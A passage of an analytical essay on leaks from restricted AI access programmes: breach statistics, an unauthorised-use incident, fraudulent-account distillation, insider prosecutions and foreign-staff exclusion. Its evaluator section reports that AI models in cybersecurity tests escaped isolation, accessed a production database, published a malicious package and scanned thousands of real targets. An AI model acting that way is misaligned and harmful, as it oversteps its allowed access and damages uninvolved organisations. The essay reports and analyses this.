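Everyone acts sensibly in both cases, but in the second the programme has a breach in more than half of all years. The developer can get out of the second case without persuading all 150 partners to pay. Once 105 of the other 149 have paid, the remaining risk from others is low enough that paying makes sense for a partner too, and the rest should follow.

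Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, analyse this kind of tipping when firms differ and the harm can happen only once, which is close to the case of stolen weights. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* describes their suggested remedy as a mix of regulation, insurance and third-party inspections. For weakest-link systems, Varian proposes a standard of due care, under which a party pays the other's losses after a failure only if it fell short of the standard. In his model, making parties pay for failures regardless of how careful they were does not generally produce the right amount of effort.

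The example probably exaggerates the problem. A bank has many reasons to protect its systems besides keeping access to Mythos, and a developer could expel one careless partner without closing the programme. A bank has the least incentive to adopt measures that protect only the model, such as keeping the model's outputs off ordinary laptops, because the bank gains little from them.

### Secrets that many people know

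Grimes (2016) applied the same formula to conspiracy theories in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asking how long a group could keep a secret if each member had a tiny yearly chance of revealing it, by accident or on purpose. He estimated that chance from three scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each scandal had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was.

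The estimated risk of exposure ranged from about 4 in a million per person per year, for PRISM, to about 245 in a million, for the FBI. At the lowest estimate, a group can have about 2,500 members and keep its total risk of exposure under 5% for five years. To stay under 5% for a century, it can have at most 125 members.

Grimes admits several weaknesses. All three of his secrets came out, so they may have been more likely to leak than secrets that stayed hidden, which would make his estimate of p too high. He also had to guess how many people knew each secret. For PRISM he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, although far fewer would have known about the programme, and this makes the estimate too low. It isn't clear which error is larger.

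The paper also contained equations that were wrong for groups whose size changes, such as a growing list of partners. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed them and left the conclusions for constant groups unchanged. But Grimes's model still uses 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as the average number of leaks per year. A probability can't exceed 1, so the model allows at most one leak a year on average. This limits the chance of exposure within a year to 63%, even for a million people. For 150 organisations with a p of 0.5%, the model gives 41%, while the simple formula gives 53%. The difference is negligible when the yearly risk is small.

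Grimes reused the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, where he describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that a group that has kept its secret for ten years is no more or less likely to lose it tomorrow than a new one. This assumption is doubtful for real organisations, because companies learn from mistakes and employees develop grudges.

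Grimes's model can't be used to estimate p, the chance that any one person leaks in a given year, for AI access. If 5,000 people had access to Mythos, his lowest estimate would put the yearly chance of a leak at 2%, and his highest at 71%. Some of the leakers he studied were also exposing what they saw as wrongdoing. People who sell exploits have a different motive, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally common. But with AI access too, limiting who knows a secret is often easier than finding people who never let one slip.

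### What the breach surveys measure

Large surveys of ordinary data breaches look like a better source for p. The best known, *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) by the American telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 31,000 security incidents between October 2024 and November 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in organisations from 145 countries. Third parties played a part in 48% of the breaches. The share was 30% a year earlier and 15% the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

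Verizon's full *2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that the third-party category includes breaches involving suppliers that store an organisation's data, suppliers whose connection or stolen login lets an attacker in, and flaws in software that the victim bought. A breach at a hospital that fell behind on its updates can therefore count as third-party even if no supplier could log in to the hospital's systems. A supplier with a login is the closest match to a Glasswing partner, but the 48% figure doesn't separate those suppliers from the rest of the category.

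The share also ranges from 32% in healthcare to 68% in retail, and reaches 74% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Verizon does not claim that its sample represents all breaches. Its contributors change from year to year, and this time it collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. The extra data may explain part of the rise, since many of the best-known attacks in the period went through suppliers.

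In most of these cases the third party was probably also a victim. Verizon counts a business partner as the attacker only if the partner started the incident, and it found few such cases. Outsiders were behind 88% of breaches, while an organisation's own staff were involved in 12%, often because of mistakes. In ordinary breaches, stolen logins and software flaws are a much more common problem than malicious partners, although a partner's deliberate misuse may be harder to notice.

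A smaller survey by SecurityScorecard (2025), which like Black Kite sells ratings of suppliers' security, linked a lower share, 35.5% of 1,000 breaches in 2024, to third-party access. That share depends partly on how SecurityScorecard chose its sample, because it deliberately included a majority of breaches that did not involve third parties, for comparison.

A survey of this kind measures the share of breaches that involved a third party, but p is the share of organisations that will have a breach, so even a perfect survey would not supply it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 companies have a breach in a year, 5 of them through a supplier. The third-party share is 50%. If 500 companies have a breach instead, 250 of them through a supplier, the share is still 50%, but a company is 50 times as likely to have a breach. The share could even rise while every company became safer, if companies stopped other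 kinds of attack faster than attacks through suppliers.

SecurityScorecard's *58% of Breaches Impacting Leading U.S. Federal Contractors* reports both kinds of figure for companies that work for the US government. Third parties were involved in 58% of the contractors' breaches, while 35% of the contractors had had a publicly reported breach. Only the 35% figure is even the right type of number for p.

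Other per-company figures are also high. UpGuard's *Nearly 1 in 3 Top Higher Education Vendors Had a Security Breach* (2026) covers the period since 2024. Black Kite found that 18% of the 50 suppliers most often shared by the world's 2,000 largest companies had suffered a verified breach in the previous twelve months. Several of Glasswing's launch partners are large, widely used suppliers like these. If p were 18%, at least one of 50 partners would almost certainly be breached every year.

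But most breaches at a company like Microsoft or Cisco would never touch its access to Mythos. An attacker might steal a marketing database or an old email archive instead. So p is the chance that a partner has any breach, multiplied by the chance that the breach reaches the model or its findings. If the chance of any breach is 18%, p is 0.5% only when one breach in 36 gets that far. None of these surveys measures that fraction, which depends heavily on how each partner stores its logins and its lists of unpatched flaws.

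## What leaks through contractors, partners and customers show

A supplier's breach has apparently reached a restricted AI model at least once, though breach surveys can't show how often this happens. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group of outsiders reportedly began using the model without permission. Four other cases from the same year involve a supplier of training data, customers who lied about who they were, a testing partner and, outside AI, a Danish company with two employees.

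### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The group met in a private Discord channel, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Its members were interested in unreleased AI models, and one worked for an Anthropic contractor. That person had permission to use Anthropic's models and software for evaluation, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. The group combined this access with information from an earlier breach at the recruitment firm Mercor, which helped it work out where Anthropic hosted the model.

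If that is right, the worker's login probably gave access to more than the job required. Somebody whose job included testing Mythos would presumably have known where to find it, but the group had to work that out before using the login to get in. This is an inference from press reports, and Anthropic does not appear to have published anything that would confirm or refute it.

The group kept using Mythos until Bloomberg reported the story about two weeks later. Bloomberg's source said that the members had done nothing related to cybersecurity and had given the model only harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says that the group held back to avoid Anthropic's attention. If so, the harmless requests are weak evidence of what the members would have done if they had felt safe. The members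 could only query the model, so they could not have copied the weights.

Nothing public suggests that Anthropic noticed the group before Bloomberg did. Its spokesperson said that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence of access beyond that environment. This means that Anthropic had not found intruders in its other systems, but the group was reportedly using Mythos inside the vendor's environment. In SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, a spokesperson says more firmly that no Anthropic systems were affected. The company does not appear to have published the results of its inquiry, so the more cautious statement is safer to rely on.

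All these articles retell one Bloomberg report, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, according to PYMNTS's *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos that day, but it can't show what the group had done in the previous two weeks, or whether it could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models, as the source claimed. The retellings disagree about who the users were. The Decoder describes members of an online channel, while Tom's Hardware describes a worker who let in colleagues, who might at least have signed the vendor's confidentiality agreements.

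### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI developers. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April, in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach the same day.

The attack began outside Mercor, when hackers tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source library that companies build into their AI software. Mercor was one of the companies affected. The Record reported that investigators had linked the tampering to a group called TeamPCP, while a different group, Lapsus$, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Tom's Hardware later reported an alleged figure of about four terabytes. Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and had hired outside investigators, but its spokesperson did not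 immediately answer questions about Lapsus$'s claims.

The stolen data may have included some of the developers' training methods as well as personal details, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) cites a Wired report that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic began their own inquiries.

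The unauthorised use of Mythos therefore depended on a chain of suppliers. The tampered library exposed Mercor's data, which helped the group find the model, and the contractor's login gave them access to it. Anthropic's count of roughly 50 organisations with access to Mythos probably included neither Mercor nor the contractor, so a probability model that counts only approved partners would leave both out.

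Tom's Hardware overstates Mercor's part when it writes that the breach there caused the one at Anthropic. The group got information from Mercor's data, but it would probably have been useless without a working login. A developer also has to assume that outsiders will eventually learn where a model is hosted. Tom's Hardware also reports an allegation that one of LiteLLM's suppliers provided false security credentials, but even a false certificate would not explain how the hackers got in.

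Anthropic had some warning, as it was already looking into the Mercor breach by 4 April, three days before it announced Mythos Preview. It may not have known by then which details about its models had leaked, since working out what was taken in a large theft can take weeks.

### Distillation through false accounts

Unlike the Discord group, which apparently wanted to try a new model, the three Chinese AI developers that Anthropic accused in February 2026 wanted to copy one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

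| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers for use in training, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, and the use of tools and computers | The same kind of data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
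| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 1%.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so all three developers were already excluded by nationality. Anthropic says they got around this by using services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts would have averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which probably wouldn't look odd for one busy customer. Anthropic detected the campaign only when it compared many accounts and found them making the same narrow kinds of request.

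Anthropic found these campaigns itself and caught MiniMax's while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new one within 24 hours. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, the account types fraudsters used most. The abuse of security research programmes matters for trusted-access programmes because it shows that people will pose as security researchers to get better terms.

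How much the three companies gained is harder to establish. Anthropic argues that recent Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It has long supported export controls on chips, and it uses this claim to defend them against the objection that Chinese developers are advancing anyway. The 150,000 exchanges it attributes to DeepSeek seem like weak evidence for such a broad claim, although Anthropic could count only requests to its own models.

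Anthropic's claims have some support from OpenAI, a competitor. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Anthropic also says that industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. But OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with DeepSeek, and outsiders can't examine the account records behind Anthropic's figures.

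None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. Their silence doesn't show whether the accusations are true. They might argue that they did nothing unusual, since developers routinely distil their own models, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where normal industry practice ends and theft begins. The clearest wrong Anthropic alleges is the use of false accounts, which would break its terms of service however common distillation is.

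These models were on general sale, and Anthropic made its accusations six weeks before it announced Mythos. The scheme would be hard to repeat inside a programme of 200 vetted organisations, where each new account needs an approved employer. But a copier might not need access to Mythos 5.2, because it shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2. Someone who distils Fable could copy many of Mythos's abilities, except those that the filters keep out of Fable's answers.

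### Tests that reached real companies

Developers give outside evaluators access because they want independent tests of what a model can do. In the summer of 2026, some of those tests harmed companies that were not involved in the testing.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). The tests should have been isolated from real systems, but Claude models had got into those of three organisations. One model accessed a live production database. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded. A third scanned about 9,000 targets.

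Anthropic looked at 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that had gone wrong, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six involved the same organisation. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, all of them took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing partner, which was conducting its own investigation.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first review had missed (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). By then the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same partner had built all four tests.

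Judging whether Irregular was unusually careless requires knowing how many of Anthropic's tests it built. If it built nearly all of them, nearly all the failures would come from it even if it were as careful as anyone else. Anthropic was also responsible for its models and had the transcripts, yet it began this review only after a competitor had disclosed a similar failure.

In these incidents, the models had a route to the internet that the tests were not supposed to give them. Unlike in the other incidents, nobody stole a login or copied a model. Irregular had permission to run the tests, and there is no sign that anyone there meant harm. Checking its staff's backgrounds or nationalities would not have prevented this.

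The evidence here is better than the evidence on distillation because Anthropic disclosed failures that embarrassed it, whereas its distillation accusations against Chinese developers supported a policy it favours. But Anthropic produced its counts by investigating itself. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, don't establish a pattern across the industry.

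### Denmark's population register

A case from outside AI has a fuller official record. Denmark's Central Person Register (CPR) holds about 11 million records on people who live in the country, have moved abroad or have died. Companies with a legitimate interest may search it. On 5 October 2026, CPR (2026) announced that outsiders had misused one company's lawful access to obtain the names, addresses and identity numbers of about 8.8 million people. None of them had registered for name and address protection.

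The company was Pays ApS, an IT firm in Odense that had two employees in July, according to Cybernews' *World’s worst password “123456” linked to breach of 8.8M Danes*. Its owner confirmed to the broadcaster TV 2 that someone had abused its access. An anonymous person told the newspaper Politiken that they had got in using a former employee's login with a very weak password. The authorities have not confirmed this claim.

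Danish law lets such companies look up people they have already identified. The intruder instead ran close to 15 million automated searches between about 10 and 20 September, according to Biometric Update's *Denmark weighs tighter company access to population register after second breach*. That is an average of about 17 searches a second on behalf of a firm with two employees. Help Net Security's *Data breach at Denmark's population register exposes 8.8 million people* (2026) notes that private companies may see the kind of information retrieved. Any one search could have been legitimate, and the system did not check whether the searches made sense as a whole.

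The digitalisation minister, Christina Egelund, told the news agency Ritzau that an employee of the register noticed the unusual activity on 2 October. She conceded that the safeguards around the company's access had not been good enough, according to B.T.'s *Misbrug af CPR-adgang stod på i ti dage* (2026). The register charges for searches, and an official said that an invoice had revealed the activity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hacker claims ‘123456’ password let them breach the Danish national registry*. The supposed hacker claims to have had access for nearly 22 days, while the minister said about ten. Both could be right if the searches took ten days and the login kept working until officials found out.

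The intruder in Denmark sent about 15 million requests, and the alleged distillers sent about 16 million. The intruder sent them all through one small company, yet nobody noticed until after the searches had stopped. A simple limit on searches per company would have blocked most of that theft. A similar limit on each Claude account would have done much less against the alleged distillers, who spread their requests over 24,000 accounts.

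The government wrote to all 1,039 companies with access to remind them of the rules, but did not reduce their number. They include banks, telecoms companies, law firms, trade unions and insurers. Each must have someone responsible for security and must regularly check which employees can see the register's data, according to B.T.'s *1039 virksomheder har fået indskærpet sikkerhed efter CPR-læk* (2026). The government also began to monitor searches.

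On 23 November the new monitoring detected a second intruder, who had obtained the records of about 11,000 people despite the letters and the other security changes. Police arrested an 18-year-old man, according to The Straits Times' *Data leak in Denmark hits 11,000 people, teen arrested*. The first theft was 800 times as large. Monitoring probably explains much of that difference, and the ministry credits it with stopping the second theft, but the second intruder may also have been slower or less skilled.

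Someone who searches a population register enough times has a lasting copy of most of it, while a person with query access to Mythos has only the answers they asked for. The Danish case is therefore closer to distillation, or to a partner losing its list of unpatched flaws, than to the Discord group's use of Mythos.

### Number, vetting or permission

The table gives a judgement on which changes might have prevented each incident or made it much smaller.

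| Case | Fewer authorised parties | Stricter vetting | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Probably not, because the access came from a contractor | Only if a check had shown that the worker might share access | Probably, if the login covered models the job didn't need |
| Mercor | Only if developers had used fewer suppliers | Possibly, if customers had checked the software Mercor relied on | Partly, if Mercor had held less information about its customers |
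| Distillation | No, because Anthropic had already excluded the companies | Yes, with better identity checks on new accounts | Only a little, because the requests were spread so widely |
| Evaluators | Only by luck | Yes, if somebody had inspected the test environments | Yes, if the tests had had no route to the internet |
| Danish register | Only by luck | Yes, if somebody had checked how the company protected its logins | Yes, with a limit on searches |

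Excess permission is the most common fault. The Danish login allowed millions of searches that its owner had no lawful reason to make, the evaluators' tests could reach the internet, and the contractor's login apparently gave access to a model that the worker didn't need. In each case, the authorised party could have done its job with narrower access.

Vetting comes second, but this mostly means practical checks on whether a company closes old accounts, what software it depends on, and whether account holders are who they say they are. Checks on loyalty or nationality would have helped in one case at most. Pays ApS was a Danish company with lawful access to a Danish register, and Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers did not keep the alleged distillers out.

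The number of parties seems to matter least, but it still matters. A list of 1,039 companies is much more likely than a list of 50 to include one with a neglected login. A list of 50 large banks chosen for their security would probably not have included a firm like Pays ApS. A long list is also harder to supervise, because officials can't know 1,039 companies well. In Denmark, a shorter list would have helped mainly if officials had removed the weakest companies. If they had halved the list at random, Pays ApS would have had an even chance of staying on it.

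### What a record of detected cases leaves out

These five cases are not a random sample, partly because of how they came to light. Someone close to the Discord group showed Bloomberg what the group could do. Lapsus$ announced its theft on its own website. The distillers sent millions of similar requests, and the Danish intruder ran up an enormous bill. People who boast or take a great deal very quickly are therefore over-represented compared with more careful intruders, such as a foreign intelligence service that took over one engineer's account and sent a few requests a day.

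The cases are therefore good evidence of what can happen, but not of how often it happens. If investigators detect nine leaks in ten, five known cases mean that about one more has gone unnoticed. If they detect one in ten, about 45 more have gone unnoticed. The public record doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

None of the five cases involves a Glasswing partner leaking Mythos or its findings. The single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access names no partner. That is mildly encouraging after eight months, but the absence of reports may be weak evidence that no partner has leaked anything. In the evaluators' case, Anthropic already had the transcripts of the tests, and its first review still missed one of the four incidents now known. It has far less evidence to review when a partner loses a write-up of an unpatched flaw, because a thief can copy the document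 without sending Anthropic a request.

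## What insider cases show about foreign staff

The leaks through suppliers and customers had little to do with nationality, but the proposals to exclude foreigners are mainly about employees, who can take things that customers never see. US prosecutors have charged people who worked for AI developers and other technology companies, including one engineer at Google and one at OpenAI whose cases reached court in 2026.

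### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. These secrets covered how to train and run large models but did not include model weights.

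Ding pasted the files into Apple's Notes app and turned them into PDFs before uploading them, which prosecutors called an attempt to avoid being caught. Google did not question him until December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload. He told the company's investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave. Soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Google then learned that he had pitched his own company to investors in China.

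His motive seems to have been commercial. In June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding another, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In late 2023 he also applied to a government programme in Shanghai that recruits technical talent.

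In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. He found too little evidence that Ding had this knowledge or intent while taking the files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The Shanghai application came months after the last upload. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

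On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

Ding therefore remains convicted of theft but not of espionage. This distinction can be overlooked in the debate about foreign staff. When Mint covered Amy Kremer's warning about foreigners at AI companies, it cited Ding's January conviction for stealing secrets "to benefit China" without mentioning that the judge had overturned the espionage counts.

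### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, about two days after it was installed. It was plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and government dealings. Alfozan had no authority to use the room. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, but prosecutors identified it as a model that sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times'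 *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors say he customised and encrypted his recorders.

OpenAI says its AI models helped trace the recorder to an employee. The room had no security camera in late September, so the company installed one after finding the recorder. Prosecutors say the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that security staff opened a bag he had left in another room that day and found a similar recorder with his wallet and ID. Investigators found that he had used a workplace tool to ask where executives met. Someone had also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a recorder.

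The complaint gives no motive (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). When prosecutors later asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail, they described his contacts in Saudi Arabia. A member of the royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project there, and he had replied that he would stay at OpenAI until his shares vested (Hindustan Times, *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*). A Saudi military official had paid for Alfozan's wife and son to fly home after the arrest. His lawyer said that Alfozan had booked his own trip before he came under investigation, for family and immigration reasons (Outlook India, *Former OpenAI Engineer Accused Of Secretly Recording Meetings*).

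These contacts could give him a reason to flee or a buyer for his recordings, but they don't prove that he was working for anyone. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* relays these details from the New York Times.

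If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, he could have learned a great deal without any special access to OpenAI's systems. The company said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Limits on who can open a file don't protect the same information when executives discuss it aloud. A camera in the room helps with this problem, regardless of the employee's nationality.

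### Citizens and moves between rivals

In 2019 prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, and Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi, of passing on private information about critics of the Saudi government. Prosecutors said Saudi Arabia had rewarded the men with hundreds of thousands of dollars and, in one case, a luxury watch (Fox59, *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia*, 2019). A court sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison. Alzabarah left the country and did not stand trial with him.

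Xiaolang Zhang, a Chinese-born hardware engineer at Apple, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret about self-driving cars. He got 120 days in prison, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets*.

Anthony Levandowski also stole self-driving secrets. He took them from Google and later became an executive at Uber, another American company. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Ding's sentence was about six months shorter. A developer can lose its secrets to a competitor in the same city, and checks for foreign influence would do little to prevent that.

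### Who a ban would have covered

The Commerce Department's first letter in June covered foreign persons, a category that leaves out permanent residents. The table applies that definition to the five employees with reported links to China or Saudi Arabia.

| Employee | Status | Outcome in court | Would a ban on foreign persons have covered him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Chinese citizen, permanent resident from 2021 | Guilty of stealing trade secrets; appealing | Not when he took the files |
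| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Saudi citizen, permanent resident from 2020 | Awaiting trial; pleaded not guilty | No |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Chinese-born permanent resident | Pleaded guilty | No, if he already had his green card |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | US citizen | Sentenced to 42 months | No |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Saudi citizen | Charged; left the country | Yes, unless he was a permanent resident |

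A ban in 2019 might have stopped Google from hiring Ding that year, but he could have joined two years later, still before he began taking files. OpenAI hired Alfozan about five years after he got his green card. In these cases, a ban based on the export-law category would have excluded people on work visas but missed most of the employees whom prosecutors accused.

A citizens-only rule would have excluded Ding and Alfozan, so their cases are better evidence for that rule than for the less strict ban the government tried. But a citizens-only rule would not have excluded Abouammo, and Alfozan had already applied for citizenship. The eleven senators' proposal to bar Chinese citizens would have excluded Ding but neither of the Saudis.

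A review of foreign contacts might have done better with Alfozan. His online profile listed him as a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh, and he said on a podcast that he visited Saudi Arabia three or four times a year. Many honest engineers have similar ties, though. A review at hiring would probably have found nothing on Ding, because he began talking to the first Chinese start-up about three years after he was hired. He then hid his ties to both companies from Google.

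The published accounts of these cases describe money, ambition and recruitment, but no threats to relatives, which supporters of excluding foreign staff fear. This is only weak evidence that such threats are rare, because an employee acting under threat has good reason to keep quiet.

### Why prosecutions cannot give a rate

Testing whether foreign staff are more likely to become insiders requires the number of insiders among foreign and American staff, and the total number of staff in each group. Prosecutions provide neither. If 60% of a developer's engineers were born abroad and birthplace made no difference, about 60% of the insiders among them would also be foreign-born.

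Investigators can distort the record further by watching some groups more closely than others. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 foreigners and 1,000 Americans, and ten people in each group steal from it. Investigators watch the foreigners more closely, so they catch six of the foreign thieves but only two of the American ones. A count of prosecutions would make foreigners look three times as likely to steal, although the true rates are equal. If the company then watched foreigners even more closely, the next count would overstate the difference even more.

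Leaks to domestic rivals may attract less official attention than leaks to foreign governments. FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and counterintelligence officers look for foreign governments. A company whose secrets leak to a rival in San Francisco may also prefer to sue or settle quietly. When Alfozan was arrested, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American technology from "foreign threats". About six weeks later, Judge Tse said there was no spy story before him.

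The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because an insider with a government's help may be harder to catch than an engineer acting alone and can more easily find refuge abroad. In a separate case involving files from Google and other companies, the FBI said the accused engineers had taken "deliberate steps to evade detection", according to the Justice Department. Nobody knows how many insiders have evaded detection.

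Counting more prosecutions by nationality would not remove these problems, and the result would depend on definitions. A count of people convicted of economic espionage would have included Ding in February 2026 but not in September. Abouammo is American by citizenship, but his case would count as foreign espionage if cases were classified by who received the information.

### Excluding foreigners or checking everyone

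The two policies can be compared using invented numbers. A developer has 2,000 staff, of whom 800 are foreign nationals. Four of the staff are insiders, and three of them are foreign.

If the developer excludes all foreign nationals, it removes three insiders and 797 innocent people, but the American insider stays. Suppose it instead checks everyone, using a check that catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. On average, the check catches 3.2 of the four insiders and flags about 100 of the 1,996 innocent people. It therefore catches about as many insiders as exclusion removes, but affects about an eighth as many innocent people.

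The comparison depends on the assumptions, and the table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Insiders removed by exclusion | Innocent people excluded | Insiders found by the check | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 797 | 3.2 | 100 |
| The check catches only 20% of insiders | 3 | 797 | 0.8 | 100 |
| The check wrongly flags 30% of innocent people | 3 | 797 | 3.2 | 599 |
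| Foreign and American staff are equally likely to be insiders | 1.6 | 798 | 3.2 | 100 |
| Half the foreign nationals, including all three insiders, have green cards, and the ban follows export law | 0 | 400 | 3.2 | 100 |

The 80% figure matters most, because the check has to catch at least 75% of insiders to match exclusion. There is no good evidence that any check catches that many, and Ding's case gives some reason to doubt it, at least for checks made only at hiring.

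The assumption that three of the four insiders are foreign also favours exclusion. Since foreigners make up 40% of the staff, it makes them 4.5 times as likely as Americans to be insiders, and a handful of prosecutions could not support that ratio. The example also leaves out the people who would replace the excluded staff. If the developer hired 800 Americans with the same risk as its existing American staff, they would include about 0.7 of an insider on average, so exclusion would reduce the number of insiders by about 2.3 instead of 3.

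A 5% error rate may be optimistic for a check based on foreign contacts, and most of the people wrongly flagged would be foreign staff. Even at 5%, about 97% of the people flagged would be innocent, so the developer couldn't reasonably dismiss everyone flagged. It could investigate them more closely, perhaps keeping them away from the weights in the meantime. A second, equally accurate check of those flagged would leave about 2.6 insiders and five innocent people under suspicion. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, which two reviews of foreign contacts probably wouldn't.

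## What exclusion costs defenders, and how much time it buys

Most of the people and organisations that a strict rule excludes would never have leaked anything. When the restricted model can find software flaws, excluding them also weakens security, because they fix their systems later than they could have. A short list of authorised users is therefore worthwhile only if it delays attackers for longer than it delays repairs.

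Suppose that with a long list, attackers get a model as good as Mythos after four months and defenders finish their most urgent repairs after nine. Attackers then have five months to use it against unrepaired systems. If a short list keeps attackers from getting such a model until month seven but delays the repairs until month eleven, they have four months. If it delays the repairs until month fourteen, they have seven months, and defenders are worse off than with the long list.

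### What Mythos users found and fixed

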